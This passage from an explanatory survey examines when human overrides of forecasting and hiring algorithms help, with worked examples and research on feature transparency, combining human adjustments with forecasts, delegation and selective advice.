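Overrides in hiring are harder to judge because a company never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Recruitment managers could hire whomever they preferred. The companies wanted workers who would stay, since half left within about 99 days and each new worker needed paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

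The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. They then divided the number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made. Suppose four green applicants and two lower-rated yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager chose the yellow applicant over three greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, so the exception rate is 3/8. The average rate in the study was 22%.

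Hoffman and colleagues could not see what the managers knew, so they compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few. Those who made more exceptions hired worse workers. Among managers with similar applicants at the same location, hires stayed about 6% less time when the manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. If managers made exceptions only when they had useful private information, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers, so the researchers concluded that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes.

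The managers who made many exceptions might instead have had unusually weak green applicants. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but this could be due to chance. The comparison includes only rejected applicants who were still available and whom the company later wanted.

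Managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for better work. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. In that group, workers hired by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive.

The study had no record of job offers, so if every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow applicant, this looked like an exception. But the result also held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it.

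The hiring study shows that managers who made many exceptions tended to choose badly, but some of their exceptions may still have been good. The bail study showed that the number of exceptions is not a reliable measure of skill in every setting. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers may have more to add when they hire for complex or highly skilled jobs.

### Does private information explain the difference?

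None of these studies observed private information directly. They recorded overrides and what happened afterwards, and other explanations fit much of the evidence.

One explanation is that the algorithm was weak where overrides helped. Lowering forecasts at the retailer cut the error from 40.9% to 28.5%, as the earlier table shows. But repeating the previous week's sales would have cut it to 24.5%, and anyone with the sales records could have done that. The staff may just have been fixing a poor forecast. This explanation fits the manufacturers less well, because their lowered forecasts were much more accurate than either the program's forecasts or the previous month's sales.

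The results for growing products are harder to interpret. When sales are rising, forecasts based on past sales tend to be too low, and a merchant could correct this just by knowing that the product is growing. If the algorithm ignores the product's stage, that knowledge is private information, but the company could easily give it to the algorithm. The merchants may also have known which growing products would sell best, and that knowledge would be harder to replace. A company could test for it by comparing its merchants' forecasts with those from a simple rule, such as raising every growing product's forecast by the same percentage. If the rule's forecasts are as accurate, the merchants are adding no useful knowledge about individual products.

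Optimism could explain why raising forecasts works badly. Forecasts that the retailer's staff had raised were above actual sales 83% of the time. Optimism might also explain why lowering forecasts works better. If people are reluctant to expect bad news, they may lower a forecast only when the evidence is strong.

But some apparent optimism may be deliberate. Fildes and colleagues found that the retailer's staff often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. It makes sense to stock more than the expected sales if running out costs more than having some left over. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* reports that grocery managers override AI systems to avoid the risk of empty shelves. An override that makes the forecast less accurate could still prevent lost sales, or it could just spare the manager complaints.

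Staff might also change forecasts to look useful. That would fit with the food company changing 92% of its forecasts, and with the many small changes that did no good. But none of these studies varied who could see the changes, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

If staff had good information about an event but misjudged its timing, a forecast they wrongly raised one month should often prove right the next. The manufacturers' records don't support this. When staff raised a forecast after a change in the wrong direction, they were wrong again 43% of the time.

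The broadest recent evidence also suggests that private information plays a small role. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes by staff typically improved forecasts for only just over half of products. It found little evidence that staff made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025), however, examined more than 3.5 million decisions and found that planners were good at choosing the direction of a change. The two findings are compatible, because a change in the right direction can still go too far. At the manufacturers, this happened with about a third of the forecasts that staff raised.

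Private information therefore probably explains some of the good overrides, especially those based on specific events, but it may not explain all of them. Before a company relies on staff to correct a type of forecast, it should check whether a better algorithm could make the same corrections.

### Choosing the categories

A company can use its own records to decide where to keep overrides open:

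1. **Define the categories before looking at the results.** Staff must be able to tell which category a case belongs to before they know the outcome. Useful distinctions include growing and established products, increases and decreases, and the reason for the override.
2. **Check the algorithm against simple alternatives.** If repeating last week's sales works better for some category, the company should fix the algorithm first. Otherwise it will give staff credit for corrections that a program could make.
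3. **Measure whether overrides help in each category.** The earlier comparison of overrides with the algorithm's misses (actual sales minus the forecast) can show this.
4. **Test the choice on new cases.** If the company examines 20 categories in which overrides are useless, at least one will probably look good by luck.

For the third step, let b be the average miss per unit of override, estimated as the slope of the best-fitting line through zero. The effect of the overrides on accuracy is then:

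change in average squared error = average squared override × (1 − 2b)

Overrides improve accuracy if b is above 0.5. On average, they are the right size if b is 1, too small if b is higher, and too large if b is lower. Figures from Kesavan and colleagues imply a b of about 0.87 for the spare-parts merchants, so their overrides were only slightly too large.

Here are some invented results for the shop, where a typical override is 20 units and the average squared override is therefore 400:

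| Category | b | Change in average squared error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing products | 0.9 | −320 | Allow overrides |
| Local events that the forecast leaves out | 1.4 | −720 | Allow overrides and encourage larger ones |
| Increases for established products, with no reason given | 0.3 | +160 | Block overrides, or apply about 30% of each |
| Discounts that the forecast already includes | 0 | +400 | Block overrides |

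High uncertainty alone doesn't justify allowing overrides. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) describes a retail field experiment in which people improved machine-learning forecasts most when they were predicting far ahead and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. Sales may be uncertain because nobody can predict them, in which case a manager's guess only adds noise.

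The 2025 spare-parts experiment found that better forecasts don't necessarily lead to higher profits, so a company should give more weight to errors on products where mistakes cost more. It should also count the time that staff spend on overrides. If overrides on cheap products have no clear effect, blocking them would give the manager more time to learn about the products where mistakes are expensive.

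A company can most reliably test whether to allow overrides in a category by following the algorithm in a small random share of that category's cases, as the car-parts retailer did. Those cases show what happens without overrides, even when overrides determine which outcomes the company can see. The company should run the test across different seasons and repeat it when the algorithm changes. It also has to move products out of the "growing" category once their sales level off, because the reason for allowing overrides no longer applies.

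Some private information does not fit any category. A school canteen can close at any time, and the news might affect a product that the shop normally leaves to the algorithm. The shop could allow a few overrides for such cases, like the two per machine in the vending experiment. A manager with only two overrides a week has a reason to save them for the head teacher's news rather than using them on a customer's remark. But the right number will differ between businesses, and a fixed limit would be too strict in a week when several important things happen.

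## Helping people recognise and use their private information

A limit on overrides works only if the manager uses them on the right products, which requires knowing what information the forecast already includes. Several remedies try to improve how people use an algorithm while leaving the final decision to them. A good remedy would make the manager follow the forecast more closely for kettles and less closely for water bottles, but many remedies make the manager rely on it more for both products or less for both.

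### Remedies that change reliance everywhere

Dietvorst and colleagues found that far more people choose to use a model if they can modify its forecasts, and that their willingness does not depend on how much they can change each one. A company could therefore get staff to use its algorithm while allowing only tiny adjustments. This works well for products about which staff have no private information. But a manager who could change the bottle forecast by at most 10 could raise it only to 110, even though the online trend warranted 180.

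*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in *Management Science*, describes other ways to make people rely on algorithms more. In an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, giving managers feedback on their own hiring performance raised the share willing to delegate hiring to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. Greiner and colleagues found that people estimating Airbnb prices used an algorithm's advice more if they were told that it incorporated human expertise. Bockstedt and Buckman found that people were more open to help from AI when the experimenters framed poor performance as a loss.

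None of these changes helps people work out when to override the algorithm. Feedback comes closest, since people sometimes follow an algorithm too little because they overrate their own information. But a manager who learns only that their forecasts are worse than the algorithm's on average may start to ignore the head teacher as well as the customer. Separate feedback on each kind of information would be more useful.

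Explaining how an algorithm works does not reliably solve the problem either. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues) found that people used an algorithm's advice less if the explanation made the algorithm seem too simple for the task. A simple formula may still make the best possible use of its inputs, so simplicity alone is a poor reason to depart from it. The manager needs to know whether the formula accounts for the canteen.

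### Naming the algorithm's inputs

*Feature transparency* means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses, without explaining how it combines them. In the second study of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested it on 521 participants who predicted product demand. For some participants, they added one sentence to the instructions stating which product feature the algorithm used. Prediction error fell by 25%.

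The sentence changed the weight on the algorithm in opposite directions for the two kinds of product:

| Products | Weight without the sentence | Weight with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Private information matters little | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Private information matters a lot | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The gap between the two weights tripled, from 0.09 to 0.27, but if the two kinds of product are equally common, the average weight barely changed, from about 0.33 to 0.32. One would expect this pattern from a remedy that corrects both over-adherence and under-adherence. A researcher who measured only average reliance would have concluded that the sentence had no effect.

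A weight of 0.45 is still far too low for products where private information matters little. Participants should have almost copied the algorithm's prediction for these products, but they moved less than halfway to it. The earlier calculation gives a sense of how much this matters. It assumed that people's own mistakes were typically about 30 units, and that private information was worth 3 units for half the products and 75 for the rest.

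| Weights used | Typical error when private information matters little | Typical error when it matters a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence (0.37 and 0.28) | 18.9 | 30.1 |
| With the sentence (0.45 and 0.18) | 16.6 | 28.1 |
| Best weights (0.99 and 0.14) | 3.0 | 27.9 |

With these invented figures, the sentence removes about 90% of the avoidable error where private information matters a lot, but only about 15% where it matters little. The real improvement of 25% was larger than the table implies. This may be because the assumed mistakes are the wrong size, or because some participants stopped averaging and instead added the effect of their private information to the algorithm's prediction.

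It makes sense that feature transparency would reduce over-adherence more than under-adherence. A participant who learns that the algorithm uses only A can see that it must be wrong when B is large. When B is small, the participant must realise that their own reading of A adds nothing. This is less obvious, because knowing that the algorithm uses A does not show that it uses A better than they do.

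Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried describing the algorithm's training data, but this did not help. The description may give people an idea of how much data the algorithm was trained on, but an algorithm trained on thousands of products could have used both A and B or only A, so participants would still not know whether B was private information. At most, the description gives them a reason to trust the algorithm more, or less, for every product.

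Feature transparency may therefore need only a short note, but the note must list the algorithm's inputs. Listing weather and discounts could stop the European retailer's planners from double counting them, which a note about the millions of past sales behind the system could not do.

### Dividing the work between the algorithm and the person

Even with feature transparency, most people seem to keep averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's. In their third study, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to steer participants away from this and towards using only their private information when they departed from the algorithm's prediction. According to *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, prediction error fell by 34%.

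The earlier example shows why this can work better. The algorithm predicts 211 for each of two products, whose true demand is 286 and 214. The participant first guesses 250 and 190, and averaging with the weights from the second study gives 243 and 199. Suppose instead that the participant ignores the first guesses and asks only how much B should add to the algorithm's prediction. The right answers are 75 and 3. Even if the participant answers 60 and 5, the final estimates are 271 and 216, and the errors shrink from 43 and 15 to 15 and 2.

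The 34% and the 25% come from separate experiments, so the nine-point difference does not measure how much the new strategy adds to feature transparency. The strategy also depends on feature transparency, because people need to know which information is private before they can use it as their only reason to depart from the algorithm's prediction.

Jones and Brown had already described a *division of labour* between a person and a computer model in 2002, before these experiments. The model handles the factors it includes, and the person concentrates on what it leaves out. Balakrishnan and colleagues turned this idea into an intervention for people who make the final prediction themselves. Other researchers have kept the division but collect people's adjustments and have an algorithm combine them into the final prediction, as the next section describes.

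Dividing the work removes people's mistakes about public information but keeps their mistakes about private information. Let P be the average squared mistake a person makes about the public information, N the average squared mistake about what their private information implies, and V its average squared effect. Assume that the mistakes average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the effect. Someone who averages with the best possible weight is left with an average squared error of:

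(P + N) × V / (P + N + V)

Someone who copies the algorithm and adds the full estimated effect of their private information is left with N. Dividing the work is therefore better than the best averaging when:

N × (P + N) < P × V

The strategy works well if people read the public information poorly (large P), judge accurately what their private information implies (small N), and have private information worth using (large V). Suppose they are typically off by 30 units when they read the public information and by 20 when they judge their private information.

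| What the person does | Typical error when private information is worth 3 | Typical error when it is worth 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the algorithm | 3.0 | 75.0 |
| Averages with the best weight | 3.0 | 32.5 |
| Adds the full estimated effect | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Adds the right share of it | 3.0 | 19.3 |

When private information matters a lot, dividing the work is much better than averaging, even though the person is often wrong by 20. When it matters little, the same mistakes make the forecast far worse than the algorithm's alone. The right share is then only about 2%, so the person should leave the forecast unchanged. A shop manager who stops averaging but takes every customer's remark at full strength is making a different error.

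People can also misjudge which circumstances are unusual. Suppose a street market brings extra customers to the shop almost every Saturday. The program has no input for markets, but its forecast already includes the market's usual effect because it is based on past sales. A manager who overlooks this might add 30 sales for this Saturday's market. The manager should add almost nothing in an ordinary week, and should lower the forecast when the organisers cancel the market. A forecast can include the average effect of a factor that isn't one of its inputs, so an adjustment is useful only for how this week differs from the weeks the algorithm learned from.

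### Showing people what their adviser can see

Experiments in which advisers see different things help to show whether people can adjust to those differences at all. In *Seeing Things Differently* (Kumar, Tham and Steyvers, 2025), participants estimated how many objects were in a jar. The jars held disks, cylinders or spheres, and participants saw each jar from one of five angles. Stacked disks are easy to count from the side, while cylinders are easier to count from above.

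The researchers first confirmed that people understood this. They showed 200 participants pairs of views and asked which would give the better estimate. The answers closely matched the views from which another 100 people had made smaller errors. In the main experiment, 275 participants estimated the number of objects, then saw an adviser's estimate and a picture of an empty jar from the adviser's angle, and could revise their answer. Some believed that the adviser was a person and others that it was an AI, although all the advice came from people.

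Participants gave the advice more weight when the adviser had the better view. To check that they were comparing the two views, the researchers tested whether the weight depended on the difference in quality between the views or on the quality of only one. The difference explained the results better for all three shapes and both kinds of adviser. The evidence for this was overwhelming for disks but much weaker for spheres with a supposed AI adviser, where the data favoured the difference over the quality of the participant's own view alone by a factor of only about six.

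This suggests that people can avoid naive advice weighting. They adjust their reliance from case to case if they can see who is better placed to judge. But every participant in the main experiment saw the adviser's angle, so the study does not show how much seeing it improved their use of the advice. A list of inputs is also harder to interpret than a picture. The manager can see from the list that the forecast leaves out school canteens, but still has to work out whether that matters this week.

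Participants also still generally favoured their own estimates, though less when they believed the adviser was an AI. The same bias persisted in the urn experiments by Conlon and colleagues, even when participants watched their partner draw the balls. Showing people what their adviser knows can therefore help them vary their reliance in the right direction, but they may still rely on the adviser too little overall, as with the weight of 0.45 in the demand study.

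### Highlighting a few important facts

A full list of inputs may be too long to use. A program that forecasts house prices might use 40 characteristics, and few buyers would study all of them. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) analyse an alternative in which the algorithm examines every characteristic of a case and shows the person the few that matter most for that case, instead of giving a prediction. The person then combines those facts with anything else they know.

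Highlighting facts can help someone with private information in two ways. A doctor who sees that the algorithm has highlighted a patient's low blood pressure can work out how it fits with something the patient just mentioned, which is difficult with only a risk estimate of 40%. The doctor can also check the highlighted fact in the record. Guo and Spiess point out that this remains true even if a language model selects the facts, whereas a summary written by the model might contain mistakes.

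How well highlighting works depends on what people infer from the choice of facts. If X is all the characteristics of a case and the algorithm shows the set I, a *naive* reader forms beliefs based only on the values shown:

P(X | values shown)

A *sophisticated* reader also takes into account that the algorithm chose to show this set and not another:

P(X | values shown, and the algorithm chose set I)

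For example, suppose a house can have any of ten defects. Each occurs independently in 10% of houses and lowers the price by $10,000. The algorithm can show up to two defects, and one particular house has a single defect. A sophisticated reader who sees only one defect knows that the algorithm would have shown a second if there had been one, and correctly subtracts $10,000. A naive reader subtracts $10,000 for the visible defect and another $1,000 for each of the other nine, because each has a 10% chance of being present. This makes the naive reader's estimate $9,000 too low. If the algorithm had shown this reader nothing, the reader would have subtracted $1,000 for each of the ten possible defects, which adds up to the correct $10,000.

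Guo and Spiess find the same effect in their general model. Showing fewer facts than the limit allows can be best, because an extra true fact may mislead people more than it helps them.

Guo and Spiess give two reasons against designing the highlighting for sophisticated readers, even though these readers never do worse than naive ones under the best policy for each. The first is that finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method can be relied on to solve large cases in a reasonable time. For naive readers, the time needed grows manageably with the number of characteristics, as long as the number shown is fixed.

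The other reason is that a policy designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. In an extreme case, the algorithm could use its choice of which feature to show as a code for the number of defects in a house. It might show the colour of the front door when there are no defects and the colour of the roof when there are five. Readers who know the code would learn everything important, but naive readers would learn only an irrelevant colour. A policy designed for naive readers can also fall far short of what sophisticated readers could have achieved with a policy designed for them, but they can still use it at least as well as naive readers do.

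Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers. A *greedy* method starts with the most helpful fact and keeps adding the next most helpful one. When the characteristics are independent and each has two possible values, this method gives the best possible result for naive readers, and sophisticated readers do better still.

A simulation based on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area tested the approach. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ten. It even did better than showing all 43 characteristics other than the price.

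The gain in the last result would probably be smaller with a real program. A reader who made perfect use of all 43 characteristics could do better on average with ten of them only if the choice of those ten reflected something beyond the 43, such as the price itself. In the model, the algorithm sees everything about a case, including the price, before it chooses, but a real program would not know the price it was helping someone to estimate. The readers were also simulated, and they knew exactly how characteristics usually go together.

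Guo and Spiess's main model assumes that the person has no private information, which they cover in an extension. Highlighting could mislead people who do have some. If the shop's program highlights last week's sales and the recent price cut beside its forecast, the manager may assume that it ignored the start of the school term, and adjust for the term when the forecast already includes it. A program that highlights a few facts beside a prediction should therefore also make its full list of inputs easy to find.

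### Timing the help, and tests with professionals

Another approach adapts the help to how much a person trusts the AI at that moment. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people reasons to accept an AI's advice when their trust was low and reasons to doubt it when their trust was high. They tested this on laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38%, and accuracy rose by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause at certain moments also reduced over-reliance.

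This remedy can push two people in opposite directions, which makes it more precise than a general campaign to increase trust. But it responds to how much someone trusts the AI, which may have little to do with what they know. The doctor whose patient had moved a wardrobe had a good reason to doubt the algorithm's advice. If a system treated that doubt as a lack of trust and gave more reasons to follow the advice, it would discourage the doctor from overriding the algorithm when private information justified doing so. It would be safer for the system to first ask why the doctor doubted the advice.

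Feature transparency alone may not prevent double counting. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues knew that the AI used only the X-ray, but they still double counted. Because all of them knew this, the experiment does not show whether knowing it helped. The X-ray is one input, but it contains thousands of details, and the radiologists could not tell which of them the AI had used. In the demand task, by contrast, each input was a single number.

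Two field experiments summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* are more encouraging about professionals. Wang and colleagues studied people who evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. They varied how much information the evaluators had and whether the evaluators were shown the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations, the evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The benefit was greater when evaluators noticed contradictions in the algorithm's output and used them to decide when to override it.

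The loan evaluators could therefore choose good cases to override without seeing the algorithm's rationale. However, a contradiction is a sign that the algorithm has gone wrong, not information about the applicant that the algorithm lacks. The results support training staff to look for such signs, but they do not show whether staff give private information the right weight.

In the other experiment, by Krakowski and colleagues, salespeople at a multinational pharmaceutical company performed better when the company matched the way they worked with an AI to their style of thinking. Without this matching, using the AI could make them perform worse than before. The researchers varied the help by person instead of by case, so the experiment provides little evidence about private information. But the results are a reason to expect that one sentence about an algorithm's inputs will help some managers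 more than others.

### Using these remedies in a shop

The best-supported remedy, and the easiest to try, is for the shop to print the forecast's inputs (past sales, prices and the time of year) beside it. If the manager wants to depart from the forecast, a form can ask what they know about this week that is not on the list and differs from a normal week, and how many sales it adds or removes. The manager still makes the final forecast, but has no reason to guess total sales from scratch and then settle on a number between that guess and the original forecast.

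This should work when the shop can name the inputs and the manager can judge what the extra information implies. A forecast based on a few columns of data easily meets the first condition, but one based on photographs or customer reviews may not, for the same reason that the radiologists could not tell what the AI had noticed. Examples may then help more than a list. The shop could change one detail in a past review, such as a complaint about a broken lid, and show the manager whether the forecast changes.

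If the manager can't judge the size of an effect, the shop can provide a record of how reliable similar information has been. For rare events, the manager may have to ask someone with more direct knowledge, as the head teacher had, or leave the forecast mostly unchanged.

The shop can test whether the list of inputs helps by giving it to a random half of its managers and asking all of them to note, before sales come in, which products they have private information about. If the list helps, managers who see it should make smaller overrides, or none, for products where they report no private information. For other products, their overrides should be closer to the forecast's actual errors. If they override less for both kinds of product, the list has probably just made the algorithm look more impressive.

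## Choosing who makes the final judgement

A manager who has a list of the forecast's inputs still has to decide how much to adjust the forecast. If the manager keeps getting this wrong, the shop can change who makes the final judgement. A program could combine the manager's knowledge with the forecast, or handle some products without the manager. The shop could also limit when the manager sees the forecast, or let the manager enter the news into a system that can use it.

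### Letting the algorithm combine the two

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, study a program that makes the final forecast using a person's judgement as an input. People usually give such programs a complete forecast. The researchers propose asking instead for a *private information adjustment*, which is how much the person thinks the forecast should move to account for information the algorithm does not use.

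Ibrahim and colleagues prove that neither question has an advantage when the forecaster is perfectly consistent, because a program can correct a complete forecast. For example, if the manager always guesses 50 too few lunch boxes for an ordinary week, the program can learn this from past records and add the 50 back.

But people are inconsistent, and the manager might guess 150 one Monday and 180 the next from the same sales records. The program cannot distinguish whether the extra 30 came from the canteen news or a careless reading of the records. An adjustment avoids this random error because the manager never has to estimate ordinary sales.

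The formula given earlier for averaging with the best weight also applies to a program that makes the best use of complete forecasts. P and N are again the average squared mistakes about public and private information, but they now include only random mistakes, because the program corrects the predictable ones. V is still the average squared effect of the private information. Asking for an adjustment removes P:

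error with a complete forecast = V × (P + N) / (V + P + N)

error with an adjustment = V × N / (V + N)

If V is 400, the algorithm alone typically misses by 20.

| Typical random error about public information | Typical random error about private information | Typical miss with a complete forecast | Typical miss with an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 10 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
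| 30 | 30 | 18.1 | 16.6 |

Ibrahim and colleagues also prove that the advantage of asking for an adjustment grows with people's random error about public information and shrinks with their random error about private information. Their experiments with students and online workers supported both predictions.

The program should apply only part of each adjustment, and it can estimate the right share by comparing past adjustments with the forecast's errors. But applying the same share to every adjustment would repeat the manager's mistake of treating a customer's remark like the head teacher's information. The form should therefore include a field for the source of the news, so that the program can estimate a separate share for each kind of source.

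People may also exaggerate their adjustments to get the result they want. A manager who knows that the program halves every adjustment can enter 80 to get 40. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) warn in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that any system that collects people's views before combining them must allow for such exaggeration.

The program can use human judgement in only some cases. In an X-ray task, Alur and colleagues found that human judgement could improve an algorithm's predictions for a group of nearly 30% of patients, whom their method could identify in advance.

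### Averaging in equal parts

A much simpler method is to average the model's forecast and the manager's. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) tested this in five business forecasting situations, and the combination always beat either alone. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% improvement. The paper also assessed a rule of thumb that needs no past records, which is to give each forecast half the weight.

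With a weight of 0.5, the earlier formula for averaging gives an average squared error of (M + V) / 4, where M is the average squared mistake in the manager's own forecast. Equal averaging is therefore more accurate than the algorithm if M is less than 3V, and more accurate than the manager if V is less than 3M. Equal averaging works badly for kettles, where V is close to zero.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022), prove that a person and an algorithm together cannot beat the better of the two if the weights are the same in every case. This does not contradict Blattberg and Hoch, because the model averages the two parties' *losses*, so one party's errors cannot cancel the other's. If the manager forecasts 20 too many and the program 20 too few, the average of their forecasts is exactly right, but the average of their losses is still 20. The result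 applies to dividing decisions between them in fixed proportions, not to averaging their forecasts.

### Giving each case to the person or the algorithm

A yes-or-no decision leaves less room for adjustment, so an organisation may prefer to choose who decides each case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to do this without modelling how people think. It requires an AI whose probabilities are calibrated, and works as follows:

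1. Show people the AI's probability for many cases, and record how often they decide correctly at each probability.
2. Compare this with the AI's own accuracy. If the AI gives a probability of 80%, following it will be right 80% of the time.
3. Automate the cases where the AI does better, and give people the rest.
4. Use the same records to decide how much of the AI's prediction to show people.

The fourth step depends on the shape of people's accuracy curve. In their fact-checking experiment, the researchers estimated that people would be right 73% of the time when the AI showed a 24% probability that a statement was true, and 79% when it showed 81%. If the AI showed 57% for all of these statements instead, accuracy would fall to about 64%. Because the curve dips in the middle, people do better with the exact probability. If it rose in the middle, for example because people stopped trying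 when the AI was confident, hiding some of the detail would be better.

The researchers estimated the curve from 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants could search the internet, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. People did worse than the AI when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants.

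| Who decides, and what people see | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide all cases without the AI's predictions | 68.9% |
| People decide all cases and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide all cases and see one of three broad levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides all cases | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.7% |
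| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked best, and showing people the AI's predictions for their share added almost nothing. The best arrangement also reduced the average time people spent per statement to about 20 seconds, counting automated cases as zero, from about 45 seconds when they decided every case with the AI's help.

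A program that combined the AI's probabilities with people's answers would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than 74.9%. This is a reason to doubt that having an algorithm combine the two is always worthwhile. But the program used probabilities that people gave after seeing the AI's prediction, and the researchers did not ask for a private information adjustment, so the result does not show that such an adjustment would be useless.

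The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This is reasonable when the person and the AI have largely separate evidence, as they did here, but not when they examine the same X-ray. The method also assigns cases without knowing what private information people have, a weakness it shares with the radiology proposal described earlier.

One way round this is to let the person choose which cases to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models someone who makes this choice by comparing their own expected performance with the algorithm's on each kind of case they can recognise. The manager could hand over kettles but keep any product affected by the canteen closure. This works only if managers know when they have useful information, and many do not.

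People and AI can also divide the work within a case. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes proposals by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol. In one, the AI prepares the patient's clinical background and the radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan and the AI writes the report. Nobody has to weigh two diagnoses against each other, though an AI that prepares the background could leave out an important detail. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test these arrangements in clinics.

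### Delegating to someone with different priorities

The person with private information may not want what the organisation wants. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an organisation that sees an algorithm's prediction and then either acts on it or leaves the decision to such a person.

Suppose a hospital wants to test patients whose risk of disease is above 10%, but a doctor who fears blame tests anyone above 5%. The algorithm predicts 8% for one patient. If examining the patient will move the doctor's estimate to either 3% or 20%, the hospital should let the doctor decide. The doctor will skip the test at 3% and order it at 20%, as the hospital would want.

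If the examination can move the estimate only to 7% or 11%, the doctor will order the test either way. The hospital would do better to act on the 8% estimate and skip the test. Xu proves that delegation is strictly better only when the person's information could lead them to either decision and the organisation would agree with the decision in each case. The two possible estimates must therefore be further apart than the two thresholds, which here differ by 5 percentage points.

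More private information can make delegation worse for the hospital. If the algorithm predicts 4% and the doctor learns nothing more, the doctor skips the test, as the hospital wants. If an examination moves the estimate to either 2% or 8%, the doctor tests the patients at 8%, against the hospital's wishes.

The hospital can also influence the doctor by changing what the algorithm reveals. Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of patients with a 1% and an 8% risk. A doctor who sees the exact risks will test everyone at 8%. If the algorithm reports only the average risk of 4.5% for both groups, the doctor will test no one, which is what the hospital wants. Xu shows that withholding information can be worthwhile even when the organisation could make the decision itself.

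This remedy for a problem of incentives is risky because it requires the hospital to know the doctor's threshold and removes detail that the doctor could have combined with private information. Protecting the doctor from unfair blame would bring the thresholds closer together without hiding any detail. But Xu's model shows why requiring a human to make every final decision can make decisions worse.

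### Showing advice only in some cases

An organisation can leave every decision to people but show them an algorithm's advice only when it is likely to help. One reason to withhold advice, according to Amin and colleagues, is that double counting can make a weak algorithm's advice harmful.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested selective advice on 1,096 online participants. Each participant estimated the risk that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. After each first estimate, a program decided whether to show the participant an algorithm's prediction. The program had learned from past data when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person.

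The score below is 1 minus the average squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The last column measures how strongly participants responded to the advice when they saw it.

| When participants saw the algorithm's prediction | Score | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In every case, after a first estimate | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
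| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The program improved accuracy slightly compared with showing the advice every time. The last row is an upper limit, since nobody can know in advance which prediction will be more accurate.

People responded strongly to occasional advice even when its timing was random, so the program's choice of cases probably doesn't explain their response. This could lead people with private information to make worse decisions. If the manager correctly forecasts 180 water bottles, a program without data on the online trend may flag this as a mistake and show its own forecast of 100. The manager is then more likely to follow that forecast because the program rarely shows one.

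The better overall score also hid a change in the kinds of errors people made. Participants with selective advice wrongly rated fewer harmless defendants as high risk than those who always saw the advice (23% against 38%), but they missed more of the defendants who broke their release terms (51% against 42%). A court would have to decide whether this was an improvement.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate the value of advice in each case as the expected error without it minus the expected error with it. If the system can give advice only so often, it should give it in the cases where this value is highest, and never where the value is negative.

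Two studies with 545 participants compared this policy with letting people request advice. In an image-recognition task, accuracy was 80% when the system decided when advice was given and 77% when people decided. In a task about spotting fraudulent emails, accuracy did not clearly differ (82% and 83%). On the emails, people followed 85% of the advice the system chose to give and 96% of the advice they requested.

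People may resist advice they did not request. They may also ask for advice mainly when they are unsure, which would make them more willing to follow it. Someone with strong private information has good reason not to ask for advice or follow it, so low adherence is not in itself a fault.

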